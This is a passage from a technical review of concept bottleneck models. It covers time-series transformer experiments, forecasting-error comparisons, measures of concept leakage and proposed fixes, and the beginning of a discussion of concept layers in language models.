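In the feed-forward version, the patch returned the error almost to its original level for every delay. This is the best evidence that the hour component carries the hour. The free component still came from the run with the wrong time. Since it partly tracks the hour, it could have kept the forecasts wrong, but it hardly did. The rest of the model therefore seems to get the hour almost entirely from the hour component.

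The experiment supports the claim that nearly all the damage from wrong encoder timestamps passes through the CBTL. Van Sprang and colleagues go further and conclude that the CBTL is the only encoder layer that uses the hour, because they intervened only there. This doesn't follow, since the third layer receives only the bottleneck's output, and a repair in the bottleneck therefore also repairs whatever the third layer does with the hour.

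The reverse patch would also test this claim by running the model with correct timestamps and inserting only the hour component from the delayed run. If the hour reaches the forecast only through that component, the error should rise as much as it does when all the input timestamps are wrong. If the error rises less, the other components hold a usable copy of the hour. Patching only the free component would be another useful control, because it should repair very little.

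One can express the result of a patch as the share of the damage that it repairs,

(E_delayed − E_patched) / (E_delayed − E_original),

where each E is a forecasting error. With invented errors of 0.20 originally, 0.60 after the delay and 0.24 after the patch, the share is 0.9. A patch that has no effect gives 0, and one that makes the forecast worse gives a negative number. The ratio is unstable when a delay does little damage, because the denominator is then close to zero.

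Van Sprang and colleagues delayed all four time features, so a delay of 23 hours gives most time steps the wrong day of the week as well as the wrong hour. The hour component from the correct run may therefore restore some information about the day too. That contribution is unlikely to be large, because the component's scores for the other time features are close to zero. Still, the test measures the effect of everything in the component, not only the hour. Delaying only the hour feature would separate the hour's effect from the rest.

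### Why the attention version did worse

The attention version gave a different result in the 2024 preprint. For small delays, the forecasts were worse with the patch than with the timestamps left wrong. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that attention heads may represent time in a more complex way, and that changing one head has more unforeseen effects than changing a slice of a linear layer's output.

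In that preprint, the hour component had a CKA of 0.99 in the attention version but only 0.77 in the feed-forward version. The attention version's component matched the hour more closely but responded worse to the patch. Choosing a design on similarity alone would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for interventions.

The patch may hurt only at small delays partly because it creates a conflict between the heads. After a delay of one hour, all three heads use the same slightly wrong time. The patch corrects one head and leaves the other two an hour off, a combination that never occurred in training. After a delay of 12 hours, the wrong time does so much damage that correcting one head helps despite the conflict. However, the feed-forward version has the same conflict between its slices and handles it. One difference is that the attention version's feed-forward block comes after the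 patch and can combine the conflicting signals non-linearly within the same layer.

### Which timestamps were wrong

Van Sprang and colleagues describe delaying the input timestamps but don't mention changing the future ones, which go straight to the decoder. The result also suggests that the future timestamps stayed correct, since a patch in the encoder could hardly have repaired the forecasts almost completely if the decoder had received wrong timestamps.

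This affects how to interpret the error without the patch. With only the input timestamps delayed, the encoder might place the last reading at 9 a.m. while the decoder has to forecast from 3 p.m. Some of the added error may come from this contradiction rather than from the model's use of the hour. A realistic fault, such as a data feed set to the wrong time zone, would probably shift both sets of timestamps. The patch would then correct the encoder but leave the decoder wrong, so it might create the contradiction that it removed in the experiment.

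Van Sprang and colleagues present the intervention partly as a way to use a trained model on shifted data. However, the patch needs a run with the correct timestamps, and anyone who has those can give them to the model directly. The experiment is therefore more useful as a test than as a repair.

The causal evidence comes from patching only the hour concept, on one dataset. The autoregressive component is harder to test this way because changing the linear forecast requires changing the readings, which affect every component. An experimenter could still replace the autoregressive component with one from a run on another week, leave the other two components unchanged, and check whether the output moves toward that week's linear forecast. If it didn't, a CKA of 0.80 would be of little use for explaining the model's predictions.

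### The cost in forecasting error

Van Sprang and colleagues compared forecasting errors on six datasets. Besides electricity, they covered road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways, 21 weather measurements, cases of influenza-like illness in the United States, exchange rates for eight countries, and the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers (ETT). The models forecast the next 96 time steps, or 24 for the illness data.

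*Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers* gives the cleanest comparison in its appendix, where it compares models without a free component. The table shows the mean squared error and its standard deviation over five seeds. The first column of figures is for an Autoformer of similar size with no bottleneck, and the last is for the linear autoregressive model.

| Dataset | No bottleneck | Feed-forward CBTL | Attention CBTL | Linear model |
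| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 0.202 ± 0.006 | 0.206 ± 0.009 | 0.224 ± 0.006 | 0.497 |
| Traffic | 0.613 ± 0.018 | 0.627 ± 0.031 | 0.629 ± 0.023 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.257 ± 0.004 | 0.260 ± 0.015 | 0.281 ± 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Illness | 3.585 ± 0.331 | 3.721 ± 0.268 | 3.966 ± 0.296 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rate | 0.152 ± 0.006 | 0.158 ± 0.009 | 0.208 ± 0.026 | 0.082 |
| ETT | 0.165 ± 0.004 | 0.174 ± 0.010 | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.034 |

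The feed-forward bottleneck raises the error by between 1% and 5%, or 3% on average. Each increase is smaller than the variation between seeds, so no single dataset is enough to establish an effect. But the error is higher on all six datasets, and the chance of that would be 1 in 64 if the bottleneck made no difference, so it probably does raise the error slightly. The attention bottleneck raises the error more, by 13% on average and by 37% on the exchange rates.

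Two of these datasets don't test the hour concept, because the exchange rates are daily and the illness data are weekly. With these datasets, only the autoregressive forecast can shape the layer.

The main results, for models with a free component, are harder to interpret. There the electricity error is 0.207 with the feed-forward bottleneck and 0.280 without any bottleneck, which looks like an improvement of 26%. The standard deviation of the 0.280 is 0.165, however, compared with 0.006 for the corresponding model in the table above. Four normal runs with an error of 0.206 and one failed run with an error of 0.575 would give this mean and standard deviation. If that is what happened, the bottleneck made no difference in the runs that worked. (One failure in five is also too few to show that the bottleneck makes training more reliable.)

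The traffic result has a different problem, probably caused by someone copying the wrong cell. The feed-forward version's mean squared error is listed as 0.393 ± 0.013, while every other Autoformer in the two sets of results has an error between 0.613 and 0.642. Right beside it is the attention version's mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, without squaring), which is also 0.393 ± 0.013. The feed-forward version's own mean absolute error is 0.377, only 3% below that of the model without a bottleneck. It would be surprising for squared error to fall by more than a third when absolute error changed so little. The true value may be close to the 0.627 that the model had without a free component. Both the 2024 preprint and the 2026 article give the figure as 0.393.

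The weather result for the model without a bottleneck is also odd, because its standard deviation is 0.000 for both kinds of error. Five seeds are unlikely to produce such similar errors when the corresponding model in the other set of results varies by 0.004.

Excluding electricity and traffic, the feed-forward bottleneck with a free component performs 1% worse on weather, 2% worse on exchange rates, 8% worse on illness and 12% worse on ETT. The ETT difference is about three times the larger of the two standard deviations, so the drop in performance is clear on at least that dataset.

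Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck leaves performance largely unaffected, but they compare it mainly with the published results of the original Autoformer. Using whichever version of the bottleneck did better on each dataset, they report that a CBTL model beats those results on traffic, exchange rates and ETT, and comes within 5% on the others. The squared-error advantage on traffic depends on the suspicious number. On exchange rates and ETT, their own Autoformer without a bottleneck beats the original by more than the CBTL models do, so the gain more likely comes from differences in size or training than from the concepts.

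### Separating the causes of the cost

The drop in performance could come from the concept loss or from the missing residual connection. In their preprint, van Sprang and colleagues varied α for the feed-forward version on the electricity data. At α = 0 the concept loss is off, so that result isolates the effect of the missing connection.

| α | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.199 ± 0.004 |
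| 0.3 | 0.207 ± 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 ± 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.199 ± 0.002 |
| 1 | 1.177 ± 0.027 |

The error at α = 0 is about the same as the ordinary model's 0.202, so cutting one residual connection did no measurable harm. The error does not rise steadily as the concepts gain weight below α = 1, but it does rise at α = 1, where nothing trains the model to forecast. The main experiments used α = 0.3, which gave the highest error of the values below 1, though the difference is little more than the variation between seeds. Compared with 0.3, α = 0.7 would give a slightly better forecast and match the concepts at least as closely. Repeating this test on ETT would be useful because the bottleneck does increase the error there.

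A small loss of accuracy can also mean that the constraint is weak. In the extreme case, a decoder that relied only on its own inputs would forecast equally well with any bottleneck. The timestamp experiment rules this out for electricity, because wrong timestamps in the encoder made the forecasts worse. Replacing the bottleneck's whole output with an average and measuring how much the error rises would show how much the forecast depends on the bottleneck.

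The 2025 version of the work covers two more architectures, the vanilla Transformer and FEDformer, which forecasts partly from the frequencies in a series. Van Sprang and colleagues say that performance was "mostly unaffected" across all three architectures. The 2026 article also reports similar results but gives no error scores for the two additional models. These results suggest that the method doesn't depend on something peculiar to Autoformer, but how much it affects accuracy in other models remains unknown.

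Training at this scale took little compute, about 30 minutes per model on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. Van Sprang and colleagues call the extra computation a limitation that could become a problem in larger models, but they don't report how long the same model takes to train without the concept loss.

### Is the linear model better than the transformer?

On four of the six datasets, the linear model has a lower error than every transformer, and on weather its squared error is more than 40 times lower. On traffic, its squared error is lower than the ordinary Autoformer's but its absolute error is higher. It is clearly worse only on electricity. In the preprint, van Sprang and colleagues take this as a sign that many relationships in these series are linear, and note that other researchers have also found simple models that forecast better than transformers.

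Another possibility is that the comparison is unequal. The paper describes the linear model as predicting the next value, while the transformers forecast 96 steps, and it doesn't state the horizon for the linear model's scores. In the weather data, one step is ten minutes and 96 steps is 16 hours, so a one-step forecast would be far easier.

A one-step horizon doesn't fit the other results, though. Predicting the next hour of electricity use should be easier than predicting the next four days, yet the linear model's error there is more than twice the transformer's. The exchange rate results fit even less well. Daily exchange rates behave roughly like a random walk, so the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps, and its average over 96 steps is 48.5 times the one-step error. If 0.082 were the error for one day, even the best possible forecast would have an average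 error of about 4 over 96 days, but the Autoformer's is 0.152.

So the linear model probably did forecast many steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in, at least for exchange rates. The very low weather error could then come from another mismatch, such as scoring the linear model on one slow-moving measurement and the transformers on all 21. A reliable comparison would require recomputing the errors with the same horizon, variables and scaling for every model.

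If the comparison is fair, a user who wants an interpretable forecast of exchange rates or electrical transformer temperatures has little reason to build a CBTL. The linear model is more accurate, and its weights fully explain its predictions. The CBTL makes more sense for electricity, where the transformer's error is less than half the linear model's.

A transformer can contain a component trained to match the linear model and still forecast much worse than that model, because the concept gives only the linear model's prediction of the next value at each input step. For every step except the last, that value is already in the input. Even a perfect match therefore gives the decoder a linear prediction for only one future step, and the decoder has to predict the other 95 from the rest of what it receives.

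## Finding and limiting information the concepts should not carry

A component can classify its concept correctly for every input and still leak other information. Suppose there are four equally common bird species, two with stripes and two without. A model gives "striped" a value of 0.9 for the first striped species, 0.6 for the second, and 0.1 for the other two. If values above 0.5 count as "present", its concept accuracy is 100%. But the predictor receives the unrounded value, so it can learn that 0.9 means the first species and 0.6 the second. It can name the right species for 75% of the birds, compared with 50% if it received a true yes-or-no label.

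This makes the explanation misleading, because a user who reads 0.6 will think the model is unsure about the stripes. It also means that an accurate correction can cause an error. Suppose the model has correctly classified a bird of the second species. If the user sees stripes and sets the value to 1, the predictor will change its output to the first species, because 1 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.6.

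Trained models do behave like this. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two CBMs for computer-generated scenes that differed only in the weight on the concept loss, 0.1 or 0.01. Both had concept and task accuracies of 1.000. Replacing every predicted concept value with the true one did no harm to the model with the larger weight, but it reduced the other model's task accuracy to about 33%, even though its predicted concepts had all been correct.

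### The first demonstrations

Two papers drew attention to the problem in 2021. In one, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when concepts have graded values, such as probabilities, the predictor can pick up information about other concepts or about the task, according to Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten findings in the bottleneck. One finding is not enough to determine the grade, so these models should have been much worse than a model with all ten. For comparison, the researchers predicted the grade from the radiologists' true score for the same finding. The table gives the root mean square errors, with the one-finding results averaged over the ten findings.

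| Training | One finding | All ten findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True scores | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single unit did almost as well as the standard model without concepts, which had an error of 0.44. The unit must have held a general estimate of severity, whichever finding it was named after. Sequential and independent training gave errors much closer to those obtained with the true scores, but not identical. For one finding, the independent model had an error of 0.65, compared with 0.70 using the true scores, a difference well beyond the variation between runs. Its predictor was not trained on predicted values, so the encoder's estimates must have contained something useful that the radiologists' scores for that finding did not. Perhaps the encoder gave a higher estimate when the whole joint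 looked bad.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used integrated gradients, a method that assigns each input a share of the output, to compare how much each attribute mattered to the bird models. The importances in the sequential model accounted for 47% of the variation in those of a predictor that used the true attributes, compared with only 24% for the joint model. So the joint model's use of the attributes differed more from the predictor's than the sequential model's did.

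### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

A component can also get its information from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced concept predictions, using images for which the models had predicted the concepts correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This failure of locality occurred with independent as well as joint training, so it doesn't depend on pressure from the task loss.

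The majority-vote labels for the birds probably encourage the model to predict a concept from other parts of the bird, because any clue to the species helps predict them. A model that predicts leg colour from head shape will be wrong about a bird with unusual legs. The evidence is only a handful of maps, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing mapping methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

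### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage as extra information compared with the true concepts. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information about the output. For concept i,

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)).

H(y) is the entropy of the output, the average number of bits needed to state it. I is mutual information, the number of those bits that the concept provides. Naming one of four equally common species takes 2 bits. In the opening example, the true label for "striped" provides 1 bit and the leaky component provides 1.5 bits, so the CTL is 0.25. A model's overall score is the average over its concepts.

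Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two components share with each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Suppose half of all birds have stripes and half have a crest, with no relation between the two. If the "striped" component is 0.9 for striped birds with a crest, 0.6 for striped birds without one and 0.1 for birds without stripes, and the crest component is always exact, the ICL is 0.41. Such overlap can help a model that sometimes misreads crests, but someone who corrects "striped" will also change the evidence about the crest.

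To check the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs on eight datasets and measured how much accuracy each model lost when they set all its concepts to their true values. The correlation of this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 with CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 with ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 with an older measure, the oracle impurity score.

CTL compares totals, so a component's mistakes can hide its leakage. Suppose the model outputs exactly 0 or 1 but never detects the stripes on the second species. The component now provides only 0.81 bits about the species, less than the true label, so its CTL is 0. Yet anyone who knows from another source that a bird has stripes can tell the species from whether the component missed them. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a definition that covers this case:

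I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

This is the information the predicted concepts add about the output for someone who already knows the true ones. Here it is 0.5 bits, the same as for the original component with its values of 0.9 and 0.6. It can be estimated by comparing a classifier trained on the true concepts with another trained on the true and predicted concepts together. In artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as expected. But they also depended on the kind of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

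The same approach would work for a CBTL. One could train a simple model to forecast electricity use from the hour of day alone, then give it the hour component as well. If the second forecast were much better, the component would have to contain more than the hour.

Debole and colleagues define a third measure, the LEAK score, based on the concepts that should be least useful. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the output, weakest first. Then they train two linear classifiers on the first concept, on the first two, and so on, one with the model's values and one with the true values. If gap_ℓ is the amount by which the model's values give a higher F1 score with ℓ of the k concepts, then

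LEAK = (1/kZ) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0),

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 score of the true values, so that the score can't exceed 1. CBMs trained on human labels scored 0.10 on the birds, 0.18 on computer-generated scenes and 0.41 on celebrity faces, where the task was to predict gender. "Big lips" and "bald" contributed most to the last of these. A CBM trained on labels from the vision-language model LLaVA scored 0.99 on the faces.

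A model can have a low LEAK score even when its concepts are poor. The label-free CBM scored 0.01 on the bird data, where its concept scores were close to useless. This may be because LEAK counts only information beyond what the true concept values provide. The true bird attributes already provide a lot of information about the species, so components can carry that information under the wrong names without raising the LEAK score.

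### A synthetic benchmark

Real datasets make it hard to tell whether leakage comes from the model, the labels or the choice of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses generated images of two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents. A rule based on body parts determines each robot's type, so the true value of every concept and its importance are known.

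In one experiment, a concept bottleneck model was trained with several lists of concepts, and every concept was then corrected on the test images. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

| Concepts | Accuracy before correction | After correcting all concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotator's list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
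| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

In the last three rows, giving the model the true concept values made it worse. Bad labels could explain this without any leakage. If CLIP's labels for "square head" differ from the true ones, the predictor has learned to use CLIP's labels, and the correct values can make its predictions worse. To test whether bad labels or leakage caused the drop, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present. They conclude that the predictor had been relying on the exact numbers, as in the stripes example.

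This test needs no concept labels, so a builder can run it on any CBM with graded concepts. However, it can overstate the leakage. A value of 0.6 may reflect real uncertainty, and a good predictor should give such a concept less weight. Rounding removes that uncertainty along with the leaked information, and it gives the predictor values that may never have appeared in training.

The benchmark also includes three architectures that pass on more than one number per concept or use the image in other ways: the concept embedding model (CEM), the probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), and the energy-based CBM (ECBM). ProbCBM represents each concept as a random vector, and ECBM scores how well combinations of concepts and labels fit an image.

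A CTL near zero doesn't show that a model is faithful to its concepts. ECBM, for example, uses one encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and, before any intervention, to predict the label, as Skirzyński and colleagues explain. Its concept probabilities could match the true concepts perfectly, giving a CTL of zero, even if the label came from other information in the encoding. The results suggest that this happens. With concepts labelled by CLIP, ECBM's accuracy fell from 83.8% without corrections to 66.2% once a user had corrected at most one concept per robot.

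CEMs need a different measurement for a similar reason. Their predictors use vectors, and Parisini and colleagues find that increasing the weight on the concept loss removes leakage from the concept probabilities but makes the vectors carry more information about other concepts. They can't calculate CTL for the vectors, because estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions and the true concepts have only one, so they compare the vectors of different CEMs instead. CEMs whose vectors contain more information about the output predict it more accurately, while concept accuracy has no consistent effect on output accuracy.

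### Conditions that increase leakage

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to find out when CBMs leak more. Lowering the weight on the concept loss increases leakage. Raising the weight reduces leakage, but leakage levels off above zero, and with weights above about 10 the model may fail to learn the task. Models that pass on logits leak more than models that pass on probabilities, and raising the weight reduces leakage less in the logit models.

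Missing concepts also cause leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons. A predictor that is too simple has a similar effect. Suppose a red crown is evidence for a species if the bird has a black bill but evidence against it if the bill is yellow. A linear predictor can't represent this rule, so joint training favors an encoder that works out the combination and stores the result in one of the concepts. Leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when a linear predictor was used for a nonlinear task. Builders often choose a linear predictor because people can follow how it adds up the concept values, but this is of little use if those values no longer mean what the concept names suggest.

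Before training the encoder, a builder can check whether the concept list is incomplete or the predictor is too simple by fitting several predictors to the true concept values. If a linear predictor does badly and a more flexible one does well, the linear one is too simple. If none does well, the concept list is probably incomplete.

### Binary concepts and independent training

A hard CBM rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor. In the opening example, 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1, so the species information is lost. For hard CBMs with independent training, Parisini and colleagues found CTL and ICL close to zero on every dataset they tried, and they regard such models as free of leakage by construction.

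Makonnen and colleagues, however, cite Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that hard concepts leak as well, though less. Both claims can be true, because an encoder that misses the stripes on only one of the species leaks information through its mistakes, and CTL would not detect that leak. Joint training could produce such mistakes because they improve the output. Independent training does not favor them, because the encoder never receives the species labels. It is therefore safer to combine rounding with independent training than to rely on rounding alone.

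How much accuracy a model loses when this information is limited depends on how complete the list of concepts is. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an independent CBM on the bird dataset with only 22 attributes, and it identified the species in 47.6% of the photographs. A model with the same 22 attributes and a channel for other information reached 73.3%.

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback with changes including an autoregressive CBM, which accounts for dependencies between concepts while still giving the predictor only rounded values. They also considered adding a side channel of unlabelled information, as in a hybrid bottleneck. This removes much of the incentive to encode extra information in the concepts. But Parisini and colleagues warn that the model may come to rely so heavily on the side channel that it ignores the concepts. The same can happen with the free component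 of a CBTL.

### Penalizing the extra information directly

Ordinary concept losses require each component to contain its concept but allow it to contain other information too. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes minimal CBMs (MCBMs), which add a penalty to the task and concept losses. The penalty is on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information about the input X that a component Zⱼ contains beyond its concept Cⱼ.

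In practice, this means predicting the component's value from the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. Two striped species therefore have the same target. Almudévar and colleagues also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each component during training. If the two species' values differed by 0.1, the predictor could hardly use the difference because of the noise, and a larger weight would amplify the noise as much as the difference. The CBTL's similarity loss includes no such noise, which is one reason a weak signal can remain in its components.

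To test the method, they left some attributes off the concept list and measured the percentage of uncertainty about a missing attribute that the layer still removed, after allowing for what the listed concepts already reveal. The table gives this percentage, followed by the task accuracy, for Shapes3D (computer-generated scenes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and CUB (the birds). γ is the weight on the new penalty.

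| Model | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No concepts | 45.5 / 100% | 19.8 / 72.1% | 3.8 / 77.4% |
| CBM | 18.1 / 100% | 18.5 / 73.8% | 3.8 / 77.6% |
| ECBM | 47.1 / 100% | 18.1 / 74.4% | 4.5 / 77.1% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 18.4 / 29.7% | 18.2 / 68.9% | 3.9 / 75.5% |
| MCBM, low γ | 2.5 / 100% | 18.0 / 72.4% | 3.4 / 78.3% |
| MCBM, medium γ | 0.2 / 32.2% | 18.1 / 70.8% | 2.8 / 77.4% |
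| MCBM, high γ | 0.0 / 30.1% | 17.6 / 70.5% | 2.4 / 73.5% |

The penalty works almost perfectly on the generated scenes and much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the highest γ removes only about a twentieth of the unwanted information, and it lowers accuracy by three points. On the bird photographs, a medium γ seems to reduce leakage without lowering accuracy, but the margins of error are nearly as large as the reduction. Concept accuracy barely changes on either dataset.

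The Shapes3D column also shows that the measure misses some unwanted information. The task is to classify an object's shape, and the listed concepts contain almost no information about it, as the 30% accuracy of the strictest models shows. With a low γ, the MCBM still classifies every shape correctly, so its components must contain the shape itself. The measure of 2.5% doesn't reflect this because it covers only the missing attributes, here the colours of the floor and walls.

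The autoregressive CBM leaks about as much as an ordinary CBM in this table because leakage is measured before the scores are rounded. Rounding keeps the predictor from using the extra information, but the unrounded scores still contain it, and a user may look at those.

Almudévar and colleagues report that intervening to correct several concepts can increase an ordinary CBM's error, and that MCBMs with a low or medium γ improve the most from corrections. On a dataset of animal photographs where every model leaked little, all the models responded about equally to corrections.

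They also found that models whose layers were more similar to the concept labels by CKA, the score behind the CBTL's concept loss, tended to reveal less about the missing attributes. The rank correlations were at least 0.7 in absolute value on all five datasets. Computing CKA requires only the listed concepts, so a builder can use it to choose γ. This is encouraging for the CBTL, but a correlation between models doesn't show how much information is left in a component that already scores 0.99.

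### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. He is first author on the concept embedding models paper, so he is defending a design he helped create. He argues that most real concept lists are incomplete and that people won't accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability. If the concepts don't determine the output, an accurate model has to get the remaining information from somewhere, and he thinks its designers should control where that information goes.

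He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, each concept's representation must consist of a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it doesn't. Second, the remainders together must supply the information about Y that the concepts lack, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), and C̄ᵢ must contain everything that concept i contributes to the prediction. In the stripes example, one number would be 1 for both striped species and a second number would differ between them. A user could then correct the first number without changing the second.

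To encourage this, he adds a loss for wrong outputs after setting every concept to its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output with the true concepts put in. The predictor has to do well with correct concepts, so it learns to use them. He has no practical way to enforce the second condition directly, but he expects it to follow from L_int, because reading a concept from the place where interventions put it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with L_int and no concept loss, intervening on 22 of its units. Those units came to predict their attributes with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

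The 73.3% model mentioned earlier is his main example. It has 22 concept units and a side channel of 500 unlabelled units, and is trained with an L_int weight of 5. It predicts the concepts about as well as the independent CBM, and corrections improve it more. This result refutes the claim that leakage necessarily ruins interventions, at least for models with a separate place for the extra information. Without L_int, a large side channel makes the model almost unresponsive to corrections.

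The evidence is weaker for CEMs. Parisini and colleagues point out that a model trained with interventions can learn to put more information about the output into the vector that a correct intervention will select. They found this on two of the five datasets they tested, including the birds. Corrections then improve the prediction partly because the user unknowingly selects a vector that contains information about the output. The side-channel model can't add information in this way, because an intervention on one of its concepts sets a single number to a fixed value.

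Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a leaky model can be just as interpretable. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the side-channel model with those in the independent CBM. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, versus 4.5 for two independent CBMs with different random seeds. But the other 500 units can have a large combined effect even if each has a small weight, and the 26-point gain in accuracy must come largely from them. A user who reads only the concepts would therefore miss much of the reason for the prediction.

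He replies that an incomplete list gives only partial explanations whether or not the model leaks. I think this confuses explaining the prediction with explaining the correct answer. If a hard CBM assigns the same attributes to two species, it can't distinguish between them. The attributes then fully explain the model's prediction but not which species the bird is, whereas in a leaky model they may explain neither.

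Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts that include the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model encodes information about spread in the tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the treatment for the wrong reason. Moving that information to a side channel solves this problem, but the doctor still can't see that the recommendation depends on signs of spread, or check whether the model is right about them.

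Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may cause trouble when conditions change, but sets this question aside as a problem of neural networks in general. The robot benchmark gives some evidence on it. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on robots with six kinds of foot and tested them on ten, using concepts that covered only the first six. Leakage helped at first, since the CEM was 85.8% accurate before corrections, compared with 77.6% for the CBM. After the researchers corrected every concept, the gap was only 1.9 points, and neither model beat the ordinary network. A probe trained on the robots with unfamiliar feet recovered the shape of those feet from the CEM's vectors with 99% accuracy, while a probe trained only on the familiar feet reached between 30% and 90%. The vectors therefore contained the extra information, but in a form that a predictor trained on the familiar robots could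 not reliably use.

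## Building a concept layer into a language model

Ten findings are enough to grade a knee x-ray, but no short list of concepts covers everything a language model has to continue, which includes recipes, proofs and court rulings. Even a perfect list of topics would not fully determine the next word. In a sentence about football, the next word could be "goal" or "penalty", or "a" or "the".

Concept targets are also harder to supply for text. A long text needs a new set of labels whenever its subject changes, while a photograph needs only one set. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) divided their training text into about 11 billion pieces and used 33,732 concepts. That makes roughly 370 trillion yes-or-no labels, compared with half a million for the bird photographs.

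### Named concepts beside an unnamed pathway

In 2025, Sun and colleagues introduced Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models (CB-LLMs). They used ChatGPT to define concepts for a few text-classification datasets of reviews and news articles. Madsen and colleagues note that the concepts for the news articles were categories such as world, sport, business and technology news. A list like this suits a classifier, which outputs a category, but it can't determine the wording of an article.

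CB-LLMs therefore have a second pathway for unlabelled information, and Gao and colleagues class them as hybrid bottlenecks. Sun and colleagues use adversarial training to keep this pathway from duplicating the concepts. This generally means training a separate network to predict the concepts from the pathway while training the main model to make those predictions fail.

Even if the second network fails, a better one might succeed. Complete removal also conflicts with the task of generating text. If the unnamed pathway contains enough information to choose the word "goalkeeper", it also contains enough to infer that the text is about sport.

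Ismail and colleagues had proposed a similar design in 2024, the concept bottleneck generative model. It has a known channel for the labelled concepts and an unknown channel for everything else. An orthogonality loss pushes the vectors in the two channels towards right angles, but vectors at right angles can still contain the same information. For example, if s is how strongly a text concerns sport, the vectors (s, 0) and (0, s) are always at right angles, yet s can be read from either one.

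In 2025, Ismail and colleagues applied concept bottlenecks to protein language models, which treat a protein's amino acids as tokens. Labelling is easier for proteins than for ordinary text, because some protein properties, such as molecular weight, can be calculated directly from the sequence. Few of the properties that can be calculated from ordinary text would be useful in an explanation.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

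Madsen, Ismail and their colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that built the language model Steerling-8B around a known and an unknown channel. The results below are the developer's own. To get concept targets, they first built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in three stages:

1. The language model Mistral Small 3.1 generates 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "fishing techniques", for each of 44 million chunks of text. A chunk is a run of whole sentences, about 150 tokens long in web text and 256 in mathematics and code. The result is 14 million different tags.
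2. An embedding model turns the tags into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts these into 80,000 groups. Atlas drops about 17,000 groups that Mistral rates as incoherent. Mistral then generates a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others, and Atlas merges near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, learns from 2.3 million labelled chunks to assign the concepts to any text. It then labels the whole corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

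The final list has about 33,600 concepts for content and another 126 for tone, references to demographic groups and matters related to AI alignment.

The labels are only moderately good. Mistral also judged how well labels fit their chunks, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means a tangential connection and 3 means "moderately present". The original tags averaged 3.62, but the labels from the third stage averaged 2.94 on new chunks. Madsen and colleagues count even a 2 as a success. Human ratings of small samples were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

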